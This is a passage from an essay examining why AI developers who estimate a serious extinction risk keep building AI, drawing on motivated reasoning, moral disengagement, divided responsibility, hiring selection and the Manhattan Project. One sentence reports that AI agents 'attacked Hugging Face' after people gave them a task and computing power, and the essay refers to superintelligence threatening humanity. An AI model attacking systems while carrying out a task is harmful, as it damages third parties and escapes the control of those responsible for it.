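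Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that for some people the warnings might be a marketing strategy "at least in part" (*If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026). Mixed motives seem more realistic than pure honesty or outright fraud. Altman's stated belief has changed less than the policies he supports. In October 2025 he told an interviewer that he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's existence, according to *AI Industry Leaders*, a list by the campaign group ControlAI. This was ten years after his blog post and only months after he testified against requiring approval before release.

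### Motivated reasoning

If Altman and others believe in the danger, motivated reasoning may weaken that belief's effect on what they do. People who reason this way examine unwelcome arguments more critically than welcome ones, and so reach conclusions that suit them while feeling that they have been fair.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) showed that knowing which side they are on changes how people read evidence. They randomly assigned people to opposite sides of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, gave both sides the same documents and asked them to negotiate a settlement. When people learned their role before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. An AI researcher learns her side when she accepts a job, and she reads most of the later evidence about risk from that position.

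A researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% has clearly not persuaded herself that AI is safe. Her bias is more likely to affect beliefs that are easier to adjust, such as how much more careful her company is than its rivals, or how little would change if she left. These beliefs can determine whether continuing her work seems reasonable, because a small change in her estimate of the danger it adds can reverse the conclusion. Surveys rarely cover these beliefs, and no evidence quickly contradicts them.

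Véliz suggests that executives may also take comfort in believing that their fortunes and bunkers protect them more than they do. A bunker would not help against a superintelligence trying to kill everyone, but it might seem to help in the smaller disasters that people often include in p(doom).

The bias could also work in the other direction. People whose careers, friendships and reputations depend on the danger, including many safety researchers, have reasons to keep believing in it. Some of the industry's critics have built careers on dismissing the danger and have similar reasons to keep doing so.

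### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for eight ways in which people avoid blaming themselves for conduct that violates their own standards. One is to avoid taking in the consequences, and joking may be a form of this. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* records an audience laughing after Altman told them that AI would probably kill everyone, but that until then "we're going to turn out a lot of great students".

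| Mechanism | How it works | A statement it might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The conduct serves a worthy purpose | AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years |
| Euphemistic labelling | A mild name hides what is happening | "Iterative deployment", for releasing systems and learning from what goes wrong |
| Advantageous comparison | Others would do worse | No rival would be as responsible as Anthropic |
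| Displacement of responsibility | An authority is responsible | Democratic processes should determine the key decisions about AI |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Too many people are involved for one to matter | The companies won't stop building because one person leaves |
| Distortion of consequences | The harm seems remote or unreal | Altman's joke about great students |
| Dehumanisation | The victims count for less | One researcher's description of people as "the monkeys" |
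| Attribution of blame | Adversaries or circumstances forced it | No company can slow down alone |

Most of these statements could also be true, or at least reasonable. A democratic decision would be better than a private one, and new medicines would save lives. Bandura's list describes ways a person might live with a contradiction, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Someone who has weighed the risks and concluded that building AI is right isn't violating her own standards, so moral disengagement doesn't apply to her.

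A better guide to people's sincerity is whether they give up a reason once events undermine it. Anthropic, acting alone, has now delayed a training run for at least six weeks. Someone who sincerely relied on the claim that no company can slow down alone should now accept that short delays are possible and ask how long one could last, while someone who used the claim for comfort will probably repeat it unchanged.

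To test Bandura's ideas among people whose work involves causing deaths, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo (2005) questioned staff at prisons in three southern US states. The execution teams scored highest on several kinds of disengagement, including moral justification and denial of personal responsibility. The staff who comforted the families scored lowest. The study questioned staff only once, so it can't show whether the job changed how people thought or whether people who already accepted the justifications were more willing to join an execution team.

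The same design would work at a frontier developer. A psychologist could compare employees who make models more capable, employees who work on safety, and employees in accounts or human resources, and could question new employees when they start and again after a year to see whether their answers had changed. No one appears to have published such a study, so claims about moral disengagement at OpenAI or Anthropic are inferences from studies of people in other jobs.

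### Divided responsibility and selective hiring

Some research has studied AI engineers directly, although it concerns more ordinary harms. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often said that the questions in guidelines for responsible AI were not theirs to answer, because they built one component and somebody else decided how to use it. In a second study, Widder and other colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their ethical worries. Many had serious concerns but lacked the power to act on them, or feared for their jobs or visas. An outsider who sees only that an engineer kept working can't tell whether the engineer lacked conviction or the power to act on it.

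Work on a frontier model is also divided among many people. One team prepares the data, another trains the model, another tests it, and an executive approves its release. In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants did a minor task while someone else appeared to give a stranger electric shocks. Of 40 people, 37 continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in a version where participants pressed the switch themselves. These experiments resemble AI development only loosely, because participants spent an hour under pressure from an experimenter, whereas developers have a career in which they can read, argue and resign.

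Gebru adds that developers can shift responsibility to the system itself. When people describe AI as having its own agency, she says, "we are asking the machine to be ethical" (quoted in She Writes AI's *Warnings Ignored*). Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, similarly told the Guardian that people are responsible and AI is a tool. "The agents attacked Hugging Face" accurately describes the summer's events, but it leaves out the people who gave the agents their task and the computing power to carry out the attack.

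Hiring could fill a company with people who fear an AI catastrophe but build AI anyway, even if none of them are deceiving themselves. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 qualified people put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, and that a fifth of those 300 are willing to build frontier AI, compared with four-fifths of the other 700. Companies can then recruit 60 worried people and 560 others. A company that prefers applicants who take the danger seriously could hire only from those 60. All its employees would be worried and willing to build, while the 240 worried people who thought building was wrong would work elsewhere.

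These numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only that worried people disagree about whether to build AI and choose their jobs accordingly. The effect grows when employees who change their minds resign. Organisational psychologists have described this pattern of attraction, selection and attrition since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people often become AI researchers because they think AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then keep reinforcing that belief. Selection explains why worried builders are so common in these companies, but it doesn't show whether their reasons for building are good.

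### Numbers too abstract to act on

People may also fail to act on a 10% risk because they don't treat the figure as a real probability. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks such estimates as numbers made up to avoid keeping track of a complicated problem. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, thinks that charts and simulations give old fears of the apocalypse an "illusory objectivity". A 15% chance of killing customers would be intolerable in any other industry, but Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

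Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* connects the habit to venture capital. An investor funds ten start-ups knowing that most will fail, because one success can pay for the rest. People who work for years on projects that will probably fail may get used to treating probabilities as a normal part of the work. This reasoning doesn't carry over to human extinction, because no other success could make up for it.

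Experiments on charitable giving show how weakly statistics can affect people. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid participants $5 and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one named girl gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. Human extinction is an extreme case of an abstract harm, since it has no named victims and no past examples. The finding may help to explain why the companies' pauses in 2026 mostly followed particular incidents, although those incidents also gave developers new information.

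### The Manhattan Project

Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI in 2015, and TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* applies the comparison to the people now running the industry. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb also considered whether their work could end the world, and almost all of them continued working on it.

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to ignite the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the research. Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that he and Oppenheimer had agreed never to build the bomb unless calculations showed firmly and reliably that it could not ignite the air or the sea.

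A more famous version comes from the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who interviewed Compton and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, objected that no such probability had ever existed, because the calculations showed that ignition was impossible. So the threshold may be a later simplification. If Compton did use it, he would have halted the project at a risk about 33,000 times smaller than the 10% that some AI researchers now give. Given the world's population at the time, a three-in-a-million risk meant around 7,000 expected deaths, compared with 800 million for a 10% risk to today's eight billion people.

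The calculation compared how much energy the hot air would gain from fusion with how much it would lose by radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote it up in 1946, a year after the first test, and concluded that the losses would be greater at any temperature. They still called for more work, since the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. Physicists can make serious mistakes in such calculations. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one kind of lithium.

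The largest difference between the two cases is that no one can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, because there is no accepted theory of how such a system would behave. Compton could tell his physicists what result would stop the project and wait for their answer, whereas Amodei has named no comparable result that would stop Anthropic. The danger of ignition was also confined to a single moment, and the test settled the question, but AI has no single test after which people could stop worrying.

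Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, offers a rare test of the argument that somebody else will build a dangerous technology anyway. He joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left. He later wrote that he was the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. Some of his colleagues wanted to see whether their theories worked, others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some worried about their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let other people decide how to use the bomb.

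Work at Los Alamos continued after Germany, the rival that had justified it, was no longer in the race. That should worry anyone who relies on AI developers to stop once competition no longer forces them to continue. But many of the scientists there probably knew less about Germany than Rotblat did, and their country was still at war. Security officers also made Rotblat promise not to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure couldn't start an argument, whereas Coxon could explain his resignation to 100 million people overnight.

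Oppenheimer gave a simpler explanation at his security hearing in 1954. He said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He was talking about a new hydrogen bomb design, and added that it had been the same with the atomic bomb. In 2015 Nick Bostrom asked Hinton why he continued his research if he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was saying directly that his fears did not govern his work, although at that time he feared what governments would do with AI more than he feared extinction.

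The Manhattan Project was a secret government programme with one customer and one chain of command, while AI developers are companies that compete for customers and investors. The physicists did not stand to get rich from the bomb, so their example shows that people can continue dangerous work without a large financial reward. A president could have ended the project with one order, but no single person or government can end AI development. The physicists intended to build a weapon, whereas AI developers hope to build something that helps people. That hope gives them a better reason to continue, but it also makes it harder for them to recognise when they should stop.
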